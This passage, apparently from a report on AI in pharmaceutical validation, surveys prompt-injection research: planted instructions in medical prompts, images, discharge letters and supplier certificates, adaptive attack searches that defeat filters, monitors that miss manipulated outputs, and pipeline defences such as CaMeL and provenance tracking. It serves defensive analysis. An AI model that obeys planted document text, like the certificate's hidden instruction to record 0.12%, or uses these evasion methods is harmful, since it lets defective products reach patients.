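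An FMEA can also omit a failure. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the failures each team listed with 22 reported incidents. Seven of the incidents were missed doses, the most common type, which neither team had listed. If clinical staff can overlook a problem this common, a validation team could also overlook a misleading sentence in a supplier's report.

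### Evidence from medical advice and images

Medical researchers have tested whether planted text can make a model give dangerous advice. Their results apply to validation only by analogy, because the model's answers in these experiments are meant for a patient or a doctor, while a validation record can affect patients only through a product that has passed other checks.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model through each of 12 medical scenarios six times, three with an attack and three without, for a total of 216 conversations.

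The attacks changed the patient's message before it reached the model. Some adapted an unsuitable recommendation to the patient's circumstances, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent), compared with 3.7 per cent of conversations that were not attacked. In 69.4 per cent of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

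In the worst case, models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so every time, and Claude always refused. The researchers then tried a refined attack five times on each of three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times.

The study also reports a success rate of 91.7 per cent for the most harmful group of scenarios, based on 36 conversations. But it lists five scenarios in this group, and with nine attacked conversations each there should be 45, so the reported rate is doubtful. The main result does not depend on it.

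These attacks changed the patient's message, which would take something like a malicious browser extension. A model normally gives the user's message more authority than a document, so a supplier who planted a sentence in a certificate would not have the same advantage. No clinician checked the model's advice in the study. The study shows that medical knowledge does not reliably protect a model from such attacks, but the rate of 94.4 per cent is a poor guide to how often a planted sentence in a certificate would work.

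An earlier experiment more closely resembles a missed defect, because the models were shown the evidence. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They ran 594 attacks, many of which used faint or tiny text in the image to instruct the model to describe the organ as healthy. GPT-4o missed 22 per cent of the tumours without an attack and 89 per cent with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17 to 57 per cent. All four models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

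An attack can succeed without producing a dangerous answer. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) describes a benchmark of 9,697 medical items, 1,226 of which contain attacks. The study tested 13 older open-weight models and used an LLM judge to score the clinical harm in each answer from 0 to 4. When the attack was in a reference document and the models had no added defence, between 53 and 92 per cent of answers scored at least 2, the study's threshold for a successful attack. Between 1.6 and 64.1 per cent scored at least 3, which counts as severe.

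The gap was widest for Qwen-2.5-32B, where 59.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded but only 1.6 per cent caused severe harm. The percentages imply that each model faced 64 such attacks, so 1.6 per cent is a single answer. About 27 per cent of the judge's verdicts across the experiment were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as unsafe, which may have inflated the rates.

This distinction applies to industrial records too. An attack that changes the wording of a batch summary may count as a success in a study without affecting whether the batch is safe. MPIB also has some bearing on the insulin pump complaint. Deciding how urgently a patient needs care was consistently among the tasks most vulnerable to attacks in the user's own message, and a complaint system makes a similar decision about text from an interested party.

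The best support for the idea that manipulation mainly defeats detection comes from Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues' *What the model knows but does not say* (November 2026). They asked Gemma-3-27B to summarise the main diagnoses in 50 hospital discharge letters. In each letter they hid a false "style guide" telling the model to write a short, reassuring summary without diagnoses or medicines. An LLM judge that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50 as manipulated. Two physicians who read a sample of the summaries, also without the letters, flagged almost none.

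Anyone who compared a summary with its letter would have seen that the diagnoses were missing. The result therefore applies to reviewers who see only the model's output, like the quality unit that approved the cream from its batch summary.

Hauke and colleagues also tested a monitor that translates the model's internal activity into words. When the judge read this translation instead of the summary, it flagged 49 of the 50. The monitor did much worse when a forged system message told the model to favour a particular blood pressure drug. Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 answers, but the judge flagged only seven of the translations and none of the answers.

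### Over-reliance without an attacker

Products can reach the market after an unreliable AI-assisted process even if nobody has manipulated it. This happened at Purolea, the homeopathic drug maker that did not properly review the documents its AI agents wrote. Its owner said that an agent had never mentioned the need for process validation.

Purolea also lacked several of the safeguards in the example of the cream, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), issued after an October 2025 inspection. The company did not adequately test its ingredients, released finished products without testing them for microorganisms, and did not ensure that the quality unit reviewed batch records before release. Some ingredients were at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, though the public version of the letter omits the contaminant's name. The FDA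 does not report that Purolea's products contained the contaminant or injured anyone.

The company had stopped production by the time of the letter, but unexpired products were still in distribution. The FDA asked how the company would verify their quality, and told it to confirm that it would act quickly, for example with a recall, if complaints or tests revealed a problem. Patients depended heavily on these remaining safeguards because so many earlier ones were missing.

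AI was only part of the problem. The FDA links it to the unreviewed documents and the missing validation, but inspectors also found insects and filth in the building. A company this badly run might have skipped validation even without AI. Still, the owner's answer shows how a model's omission can go unnoticed when nobody at the company knows what the output should include. In a commentary on the case, the consulting firm Exponent (2026) says that reviewers find omissions harder to detect than false statements.

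This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted in the article, considers it the first to discuss AI use in quality systems in detail. An attorney told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI.

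### No documented case of patient harm

A search of the research literature in December 2026 found no documented case of a manipulated LLM validation harming a patient, only simulations. For instance, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that attackers could hide instructions in clinical notes that a hospital imports from elsewhere, but their examples of prompt injection are hypothetical or come from experiments.

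The search did not cover incident databases or news archives, so it could have missed a case. Investigators could also have mistaken one for an ordinary error. Such attacks are unlikely to have injured many people unnoticed, but the lack of reports is weak evidence against a few isolated cases.

### How much this adds to existing risks

There are good reasons to doubt that manipulated validation will be a major cause of harm. Someone who wants to injure patients has easier targets, such as a hospital's computers or a chatbot that gives medical advice. An attack on validation can hurt patients only if a defect exists and many other safeguards fail. Most people with a motive to manipulate validation want to sell a product or finish a contract, so they have no reason to choose the most dangerous defect.

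Falsifying data is also easier than planting an instruction for an LLM. A false number can deceive people, ordinary software and LLMs, whereas a planted instruction works only on an LLM and leaves evidence of the attempt. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes 13 documentation failures in the car industry that became public between 2012 and 2024. Mitsubishi Motors admitted in 2016 that it had used the wrong method for fuel-consumption tests since 1991. In 2017, Kobe Steel disclosed that inspection data for aluminium and copper had been improperly rewritten, which affected about 500 customers.

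Planting text has some advantages for the attacker over forging results. The laboratory in the first example could report the true count and still benefit when the check omits it, and a true count may be easier to defend than a forged one. Some contractors can't change their results, because an instrument sends them directly to the manufacturer.

More seriously, one corrupted tool can repeat its error across many products. If a plant makes 100 batches a month and one in 200 has a particular defect, about six batches a year will have it. An LLM would miss these if someone altered its standing instructions so that it ignored the defect. The attacker would not have to do anything further or involve anyone at the plant. A company that used the same instructions at ten similar plants would miss about 60 bad batches a year.

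Repetition also gives the company more chances to discover the problem, since 60 bad batches will produce more complaints than one. Falsification without AI can spread widely too, as it did at Kobe Steel, which had many customers. But an LLM tool may be used for unrelated products from many suppliers, so the resulting complaints may have no obvious common cause.

Text planted by an ordinary supplier usually affects only the checks on its own goods, so for suppliers and contractors, prompt injection adds modestly to a long-standing risk of fraud. The danger to patients is greater if an insider or vendor corrupts the shared instructions, criteria or model, although far fewer people could do this.

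## Filters, attack-resistant training and panels of models

In all the cases above, planted text misleads a model. A company can try to prevent this by screening documents before the model reads them, choosing a model trained to resist such text, or comparing answers from several models. These defences make attacks harder, but none has reliably stopped an attacker who keeps trying and learns from each failure.

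### Screening documents

An injection filter is usually a small language model with a single task, which is to estimate how likely it is that a piece of text contains a planted instruction. For the glass vials, it might work as follows:

1. The pipeline extracts the text of the supplier's datasheet and divides it into passages.
2. The filter gives each passage a score from 0 to 1.
3. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5.
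4. If the score is above the threshold, the pipeline removes the passage or stops and asks a person. Otherwise, it gives the passage to the main model.

Filters are easy to add because the main model stays the same. Choosing the threshold is harder, since a lower one catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long document. If a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 100-page batch record is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

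*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 filters on three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, contain the kind of records that software tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and customer orders. The third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Liu set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the harmless items, then counted the attacks it caught. The table shows five of the filters.

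| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A company that chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed almost every attack on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text.

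The form of the document seems to matter more than the wording of the attack. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the items containing those attacks and 55.8 per cent of the items containing the other nine. A filter that works well on emails may therefore work badly on user requirements specifications, even against attacks it was trained on.

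Suppliers' own figures can mislead for the same reason. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a competing product, discusses a filter with a reported accuracy of 98.49 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. It attributes such low false-alarm rates to test data that closely resemble the training data.

At their default thresholds, the filters in Liu's study flagged from none to over 90 per cent of the harmless tool records. PIGuard gave its highest score to a record that only confirmed a password change, and its false alarms would have stopped about 60 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Validation packages contain many such short confirmations, as well as pages of legitimate instructions. There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for these documents.

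Filters can also miss nearly all attacks of some types. Liu used a general LLM as a filter, asking it whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. It caught more than 60 per cent of the attacks involving program code, but only 1 per cent of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. These are the closest to an attack on a validation record, but in the benchmark they were still commands, such as an order to write the answer backwards, and a false value in a datasheet need not contain a command.

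*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found in controlled experiments that filters reacted more to harmful-sounding content than to the structure of an injection, so an attack surrounded by harmless text could get a low score. This is a further reason to expect filters to miss an injected sentence about the number of cracked vials, which doesn't sound harmful in any context.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

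Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, and warns that an attacker who knew which filter was in use would do better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured this advantage in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

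Their automated search for injections worked as follows:

1. An LLM writes several versions of the planted text.
2. The attacker submits each version and observes what the protected system does. If there is a filter, the attacker also receives its score.
3. A second LLM rates how close each version came to success.
4. The first LLM receives a selection of earlier attempts with their ratings and writes new versions. The search stops after 800 attempts.

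The table shows results for four filters protecting an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stock attack is a fixed text supplied with the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

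PIGuard stopped every stock attack and was the most resistant to the adaptive one, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many of the successful attack texts resembled a company policy or a routine step that had to come before the user's task. Such text would look normal in a test procedure.

People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 entered a competition with 20,000 dollars in prizes, and together they defeated every defence they faced. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent.

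These attackers had advantages that a supplier would lack, such as seeing the filter's score and making hundreds of attempts. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably resist more of the texts that got past a filter. But many of the filters in these studies are free to download, so a supplier who guessed which one a manufacturer used could practise on an identical copy.

A company could retrain its filter on the attacks that got through. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with pop-up attacks on web pages. For one type of agent, retraining reduced the attackers' success rate from 91.5 per cent to zero, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1 to 38.9 per cent. For another type, the false alarm rate rose to 76.7 per cent. The filter had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Similarly, a filter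 retrained on false corrections to datasheets might start to flag genuine ones.

Some defences test a document's effect on a model instead of scoring its wording. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software treats the document as an attack. The successful attacks redefined the task without openly replacing it, for instance by explaining that negative messages should count as spam. A contractor's document could similarly redefine what counts as a "pass".

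Adding more filters helps only up to a point. Maloyan describes a sequence of filters that rejects unusual wording, then known signs of injection, then abusive content, and finally checks the model's answer. Layered defences reduced the attack success rate from 90 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent. The attacks that still succeeded used methods such as splitting words or writing them as character codes. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

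### A security test of a validation system

The only security test found for an LLM system that writes validation tests is in Vladimirov's dissertation. The test used 123 malicious inputs in six categories from a widely used list of LLM risks. Only 63 were prompt injections, while 35 tested overreliance on the model, 15 tested whether it would disclose sensitive information, and the remaining ten covered unsafe output, leaks of the system's instructions and excessive use of resources.

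The system detected 63 of the 123 inputs, or 51.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 42 to 60 per cent). It missed 48.8 per cent, while Vladimirov's target was to miss fewer than 5 per cent.

Vladimirov's risk assessment gives 51.2 per cent as the detection rate for prompt injection, but this is the rate for all six categories together. The rate for injections alone could be much higher or lower. The number of detections happens to equal the number of prompt injections, but the system may not have caught all of them.

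Several other figures in the dissertation make the system look safer than this. They are easier to judge with all the results in one table.

| Input | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 63 | 60 |
| Harmless | None tested | None tested |

- "100% blocking" means that the system blocked all 63 inputs that it had flagged. It says nothing about the other 60. A filter that caught one attack in 123 and blocked it would also score 100 per cent.
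- One table lists all 123 inputs as blocked, with a success rate of 100 per cent in every category. A note below it explains that the table covers only the 63 detected threats, which contradicts the numbers in the table.
- The false-positive rate of 0 per cent has 123 malicious inputs as its denominator. A false positive is an alarm about a harmless input, so malicious inputs cannot produce one. A filter that flagged every document it received would get the same perfect score on this test.
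- A summary table gives "0 exploits" and marks the security target as met. This might mean that none of the 60 missed inputs did any damage, but Vladimirov gives no evidence of what happened after the system missed them.

Vladimirov acknowledges the low detection rate and explains that the system was designed to avoid false alarms because they are costly in validation work. Other controls, including human review, are supposed to catch what the filter misses. This could be a reasonable choice, but nobody measured the false alarms, so the test cannot show that the system avoids them.

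The inputs were also fixed. Vladimirov notes that the main tests did not include the full range of attacks an optimisation program can produce, so a persistent attacker might do better than 48.8 per cent.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company tests a filter with 300 malicious documents and it misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because the company might have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

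(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. Vladimirov could have measured false alarms by running the filter on the 30 synthetic requirements documents from the main experiment, but even if there had been no false alarms, the upper bound would have been 3/30, or about 10 per cent.

The trials have to differ from one another. In the study of web agents, most of the filters raised no false alarms in 60 runs, which would suggest a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent if the runs were independent. However, the runs consisted of 20 pages tested three times each. If a filter tends to give the same answer each time it sees a page, the better upper limit is 3/20, or 15 per cent. Similarly, 300 rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks.

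A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and an attacker can use a different one. The stock attack in Nasr and colleagues' experiments never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. They used 80 scenarios, so the formula would give an upper bound of about 4 per cent for that attack. The adaptive search succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

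A manufacturer should treat "no misses in 300 trials" as a result for only the 300 documents tested. The result is more informative if the documents include false values and persuasive explanations as well as commands, and if some come from testers who could revise their text after each failed attempt.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train the main model to give more weight to instructions from some sources than from others. The company's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's request, while text in a document should have no authority to give orders. The training works roughly as follows:

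1. The developer chooses special markers to separate instructions from documents.
2. The developer collects examples in which a document contains a planted command, and pairs each one with an answer that ignores it.
3. Training adjusts the model to make those answers more likely.
4. In use, the pipeline puts the same markers around each document so that the model can tell where it begins and ends.

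StruQ is a method of this kind, and Vladimirov recommends it for future versions of the test generator because it had cut the success rate of one type of attack to about 9 per cent. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ and succeeded in every case they tried, usually by planting text that imitated the system's own instructions.

They also attacked MetaSecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. Its developers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent for stock attacks. The adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against the original Llama. The extra training raised the median number of attempts before a success from 14 to 37, which could matter for a contractor who can submit a report only a few times.

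Simpler measures rely on the wording of the prompt. A pipeline can mark off trusted text more clearly or repeat the user's request after the document. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks still succeeded 99 per cent of the time with clearer marking and 95 per cent with repetition. The measures appeared to help GPT-5 Mini more. Its attack success rate fell from 75 per cent to 47 per cent with marking and to 69 per cent with repetition.

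Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier research on image recognition. Training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect image models against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout training worked better, but only for the types of attack included.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, raised a more basic objection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that filters, training and marked-off text all try to impose a distinction between commands and data that LLMs, unlike databases, lack. It concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

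This argument rules out a guarantee, but does not establish how large the remaining risk must be. The Claude models' results improved in the tests of planted commands described earlier, which suggests that the risk from attacks of that type can become quite small, although safeguards outside the model may account for some of the improvement. David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder, and mainly warns against products that claim to "stop" them. A filter that blocks known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. David C also recommends logging enough of a system's input and output to notice failed attempts, because an attacker will probably need several.

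Ranking instructions by source leaves a large gap for validation records, because it gives the model no basis for rejecting a false figure that comes from its proper source, such as a supplier's datasheet. This fits the results of Watson and colleagues, in which falsification was the most effective attack against Claude.

### Asking several models

A company can also ask several models for a verdict, in the hope that an attack on one will not work on the others. Maloyan gives this procedure for a panel of judges:

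1. Send the same material to an odd number of different models.
2. Extract a verdict from each answer.
3. Take the majority verdict.
4. Calculate the share of models that agree with it. If the share is below a set threshold, send the case to a person.

The last step is useful because disagreement can be a sign of manipulation. In Maloyan's experiments, a panel of seven models reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 73.8 to 19.3 per cent. However, the higher figure is for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that was the easiest to attack, so part of the improvement may come from adding stronger models. A manufacturer would need to know how the panel compares with its best member. Maloyan also found that up to 62.6 per cent of attacks designed for one open model worked on another.

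The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members fail on the same attacks. Suppose three models each miss 20 per cent of manipulated results and wrongly reject 5 per cent of good ones. The table compares two ways of combining their verdicts.

| Rule | Manipulated results missed, independent errors | Manipulated results missed, identical errors | Good results rejected, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
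| One objection is enough to stop a result | 0.8% | 20% | 14.3% |
| The majority decides | 10.4% | 20% | 0.7% |

The 0.8 per cent is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, the chance that all three models miss a manipulated result. It applies only if their errors are independent and the company investigates every objection. Investigating every objection means stopping about one good result in seven. With a majority vote, the panel misses 10.4 per cent of manipulated results even if the errors are independent. If all three models have the same weakness, either rule performs no better than a single model.

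A partial overlap in the models' weaknesses is enough to remove most of the benefit. If one attack in ten exploits a weakness that all three models share, the panel will miss at least 10 per cent of attacks under either rule, more than 12 times the ideal figure of 0.8 per cent.

Real models' judgments overlap a great deal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The task resembles deciding whether evidence supports a requirement, although no one was trying to mislead the models.

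Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

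The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored only 77.7 per cent because weaker models outvoted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 84.2 per cent alone. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall.

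Agreement among the models also did not guarantee a correct answer. All nine gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them, or one in 11. Every model was wrong on 51 items, though not always in the same way. Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so the models might do better on clear-cut questions. But an attacker can look for cases where they all fail, and experts also often disagree on broad judgments in quality work, such as whether a deviation is significant.

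The shared weakness may also be in the input rather than in the models. Li gave three models the same faulty extracts from office files, and all three were misled every time, so a panel of them would have agreed on the wrong answer. Giving one of them an image of the page, or the original data from the instrument, would probably help more than adding a fourth model that reads the same extract.

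## Pipeline designs that limit what a misled model can change

A company can assume that some planted text will mislead a model despite filters, training and panels of models, and build the pipeline so that a misled model can do little harm. It is fairly easy to stop such a model from taking an action nobody asked for, but much harder to stop it from recording a wrong number.

Suppose a drug maker buys an ingredient that may contain at most 0.15% of a certain impurity. The supplier sends a certificate of analysis, which reports its test results for the batch. The results table gives 0.18%, so the batch should fail. But further down, the certificate includes an instruction in small print to record 0.12%.

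In a pipeline without controls, an LLM reads the certificate, records an impurity of 0.12%, calls it a pass and marks the batch as accepted. The record passes the format check, and the reviewer sees a value below the limit and signs.

### Separating reading from acting

One way to limit the damage is to give the model that reads the certificate no power to act. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on this principle. In one of them, a separate model reads each file and answers only a narrow question, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause the model to misclassify it but cannot affect how the system treats other files. If a drug maker used this design, one supplier's text could not change the record of another supplier's batch.

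CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the idea to longer tasks. It would handle the certificate as follows:

1. A planning model reads the company's request but not the certificate. It writes a short program that gets the certificate, extracts the impurity, compares it with the limit, and either accepts the batch or opens a deviation.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the certificate and returns the impurity value.
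3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. The planning model never sees the value.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against the company's rules.

If the planted text told the model to email the drug maker's price list to a competitor, the email would not be sent, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the certificate cannot add one.

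This protection has moderate drawbacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and processed about 2.8 times as much text. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that CaMeL and a newer design both resisted all 105 attacks in one part of the same benchmark.

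Narisetty and colleagues warn that these tests used fixed attacks, against which many filters also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each action against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. But the agent's task completion rate under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent. The researchers used one weak model and one handwritten attack, and describe the result as preliminary.

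Separation can also fail when several agents work together, as the five in Vladimirov's test generator did. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected each agent in a group with CaMeL. One agent read a database containing a planted command and passed a summary to a second agent as part of an instruction. The second agent treated the whole message as trusted and emailed applicants' details to the attacker.

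The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. Most of the improvement was in two older models, since no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

On a second benchmark, which covers professional tasks, protecting each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and using separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

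The design suits some validation work better than others. A planning model can decide how to process a certificate without reading it, because every certificate needs roughly the same steps. It cannot decide which tests a new autoclave needs without reading the requirements and the vendor's manual. A company could let it read only the approved requirements, but the second model would still have to pass along any detail that appears only in the manual.

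### False values in a fixed plan

CaMeL's separation does not stop the attack on the impurity value, because every step still follows the plan. The second model returns 0.12%, the program finds that this is below 0.15%, and the software accepts the batch.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the paths in a plan without adding a new one. The paper demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click on the advertisement, since the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices. This version of CaMeL retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, so separation reduces performance much more for complex tasks on a screen.

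*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, June 2026) compares two versions of an application that writes hospital reports, including an assessment of whether the patient has Covid-19. In the original version, one model had access to all the data and tools. The redesign divided the work among agents that each had only the access they needed, and added a filter and a list of permitted actions. Kearns attacked both versions with five small models, using synthetic patient records.

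| Aim of the attack | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Leak data, misuse tools or replace the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved X-ray records | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through clinical notes | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the diagnosis. Two of the planted texts looked like a physician's notes and contained a request for a specific probability of Covid-19. Both succeeded against all five models in both versions. The agent that writes the report is supposed to use such notes, just as a model that processes certificates is supposed to use what the supplier wrote.

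Small differences mean little because Kearns grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the results, ran each one once per model and version, and scored them alone. The difference between the first and last rows of the table is too large for these limitations to explain.

The redesign also raised the share of reports without errors from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent. Reports typically took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, and for four of the five models the cost per report rose by at most 20 per cent. The original design was poorly secured, so a company starting from a better one would probably gain less.

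### Fixed output formats

A pipeline can limit the reading model's answer to a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. An answer in one of these formats cannot carry a planted command to the next model or leak a confidential document. This helps explain why explicit commands rarely steered the decision model Jev, which answers only in these formats.

A fixed format does not stop the false impurity value, because 0.12 fits it. A range check would reject an impurity of 120%, but an attacker has no reason to choose such a value.

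However, real certificates contain information that does not fit the format. A supplier may report "less than 0.05%", give the result as 1,800 parts per million (which equals 0.18%), or explain in a footnote that the laboratory repeated the test. If the format has no place for these, the model must convert or omit them, and may do so wrongly. Adding an "unclear" option that sends the certificate to a person would help. An attacker could use this option to cause delays, but not to get a failing batch accepted.

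### Tracking where each value came from

Provenance tracking labels each value with its source. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels, ranging from "trusted" to one for anything a model extracted from untrusted text. A value calculated from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. One of its rules forbids a payment if the amount or the recipient comes from an untrusted source.

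CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program against such rules before it runs. A tool called a model checker examines every path through a simplified version of the program and reports any path that breaks a rule. Because the checker works on a simplified version, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

A drug maker could bar the software from accepting a batch based only on a value that an LLM read from a supplier's document. The planted 0.12% would then not be enough to get a batch accepted, but neither would an accurate 0.12%, so every batch would need other evidence or a person's approval.

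Strict tracking can make a system much less useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo with no attack under way. An agent completed 83.7 per cent of its tasks with a simple list of permitted tools, 62.5 per cent with a provenance policy and 33.2 per cent with a stricter policy on information flow. One reason is that a model may combine everything in its prompt, so a cautious system gives the model's answer the labels of every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the labels become useless once every value carries all of them.

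*Sightline* (2026) tries to solve this by estimating which inputs actually contributed to each value. With these narrower labels, a policy against untrusted data still blocked all 34 attack actions in a test. The sample is small, and by the formula for clean results given earlier, the result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 9 per cent for attacks of the same kind.

The tracking also depends on someone assigning the first label correctly. Narisetty and colleagues found this step poorly specified in every system they surveyed, and report that one treats unlabeled values as trusted. Even correct labels would not help much with the certificate if they apply to whole documents, because the 0.18% in the table and the 0.12% in the small print would both have the label "supplier".

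### A decision without the outsiders' comments

Some text has no authority to change a decision at all, such as a contractor's argument about what "abort" means in the autoclave's requirement. In their November 2026 study of Jev, Wang and colleagues propose a defence for this case called the Provenance Gate:

1. The software labels each piece of text by its author when it arrives.
2. The model makes a decision with all the text in front of it.
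3. The software removes the text of anyone who has no authority to supply facts, and the model decides again.
4. The software uses the second decision. If the two differ, it reports a possible manipulation.

The gate needs at most one extra query. It blocked all 75 attacks that had succeeded against Jev, while measures such as telling the model to ignore the comments blocked between 41 and 57 per cent.

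The perfect score is limited evidence. The attacks targeted only questions that Jev had answered correctly without the comments, so removing the comments was almost certain to restore the correct answer. A mathematical proof provides better evidence by showing that outsiders' text cannot affect the result if the labels are correct and the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

In a separate test on 18 records, the gate accepted all the legitimate updates when it used Jev, but held back 45.5 per cent of them when it used the smallest of six models. The gate also ignores outside comments that point out a real mistake, unless an authorised reviewer adopts them. This is a serious drawback for a contractor's test report, because the contractor is often the only person who can explain an odd result.

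Wang and colleagues exclude text planted in the record itself and dishonest sources with authority to supply facts from the guarantee. The certificate involves both, since it contains the false sentence and the supplier is the proper source for the impurity result.

### Comparing the record with its source

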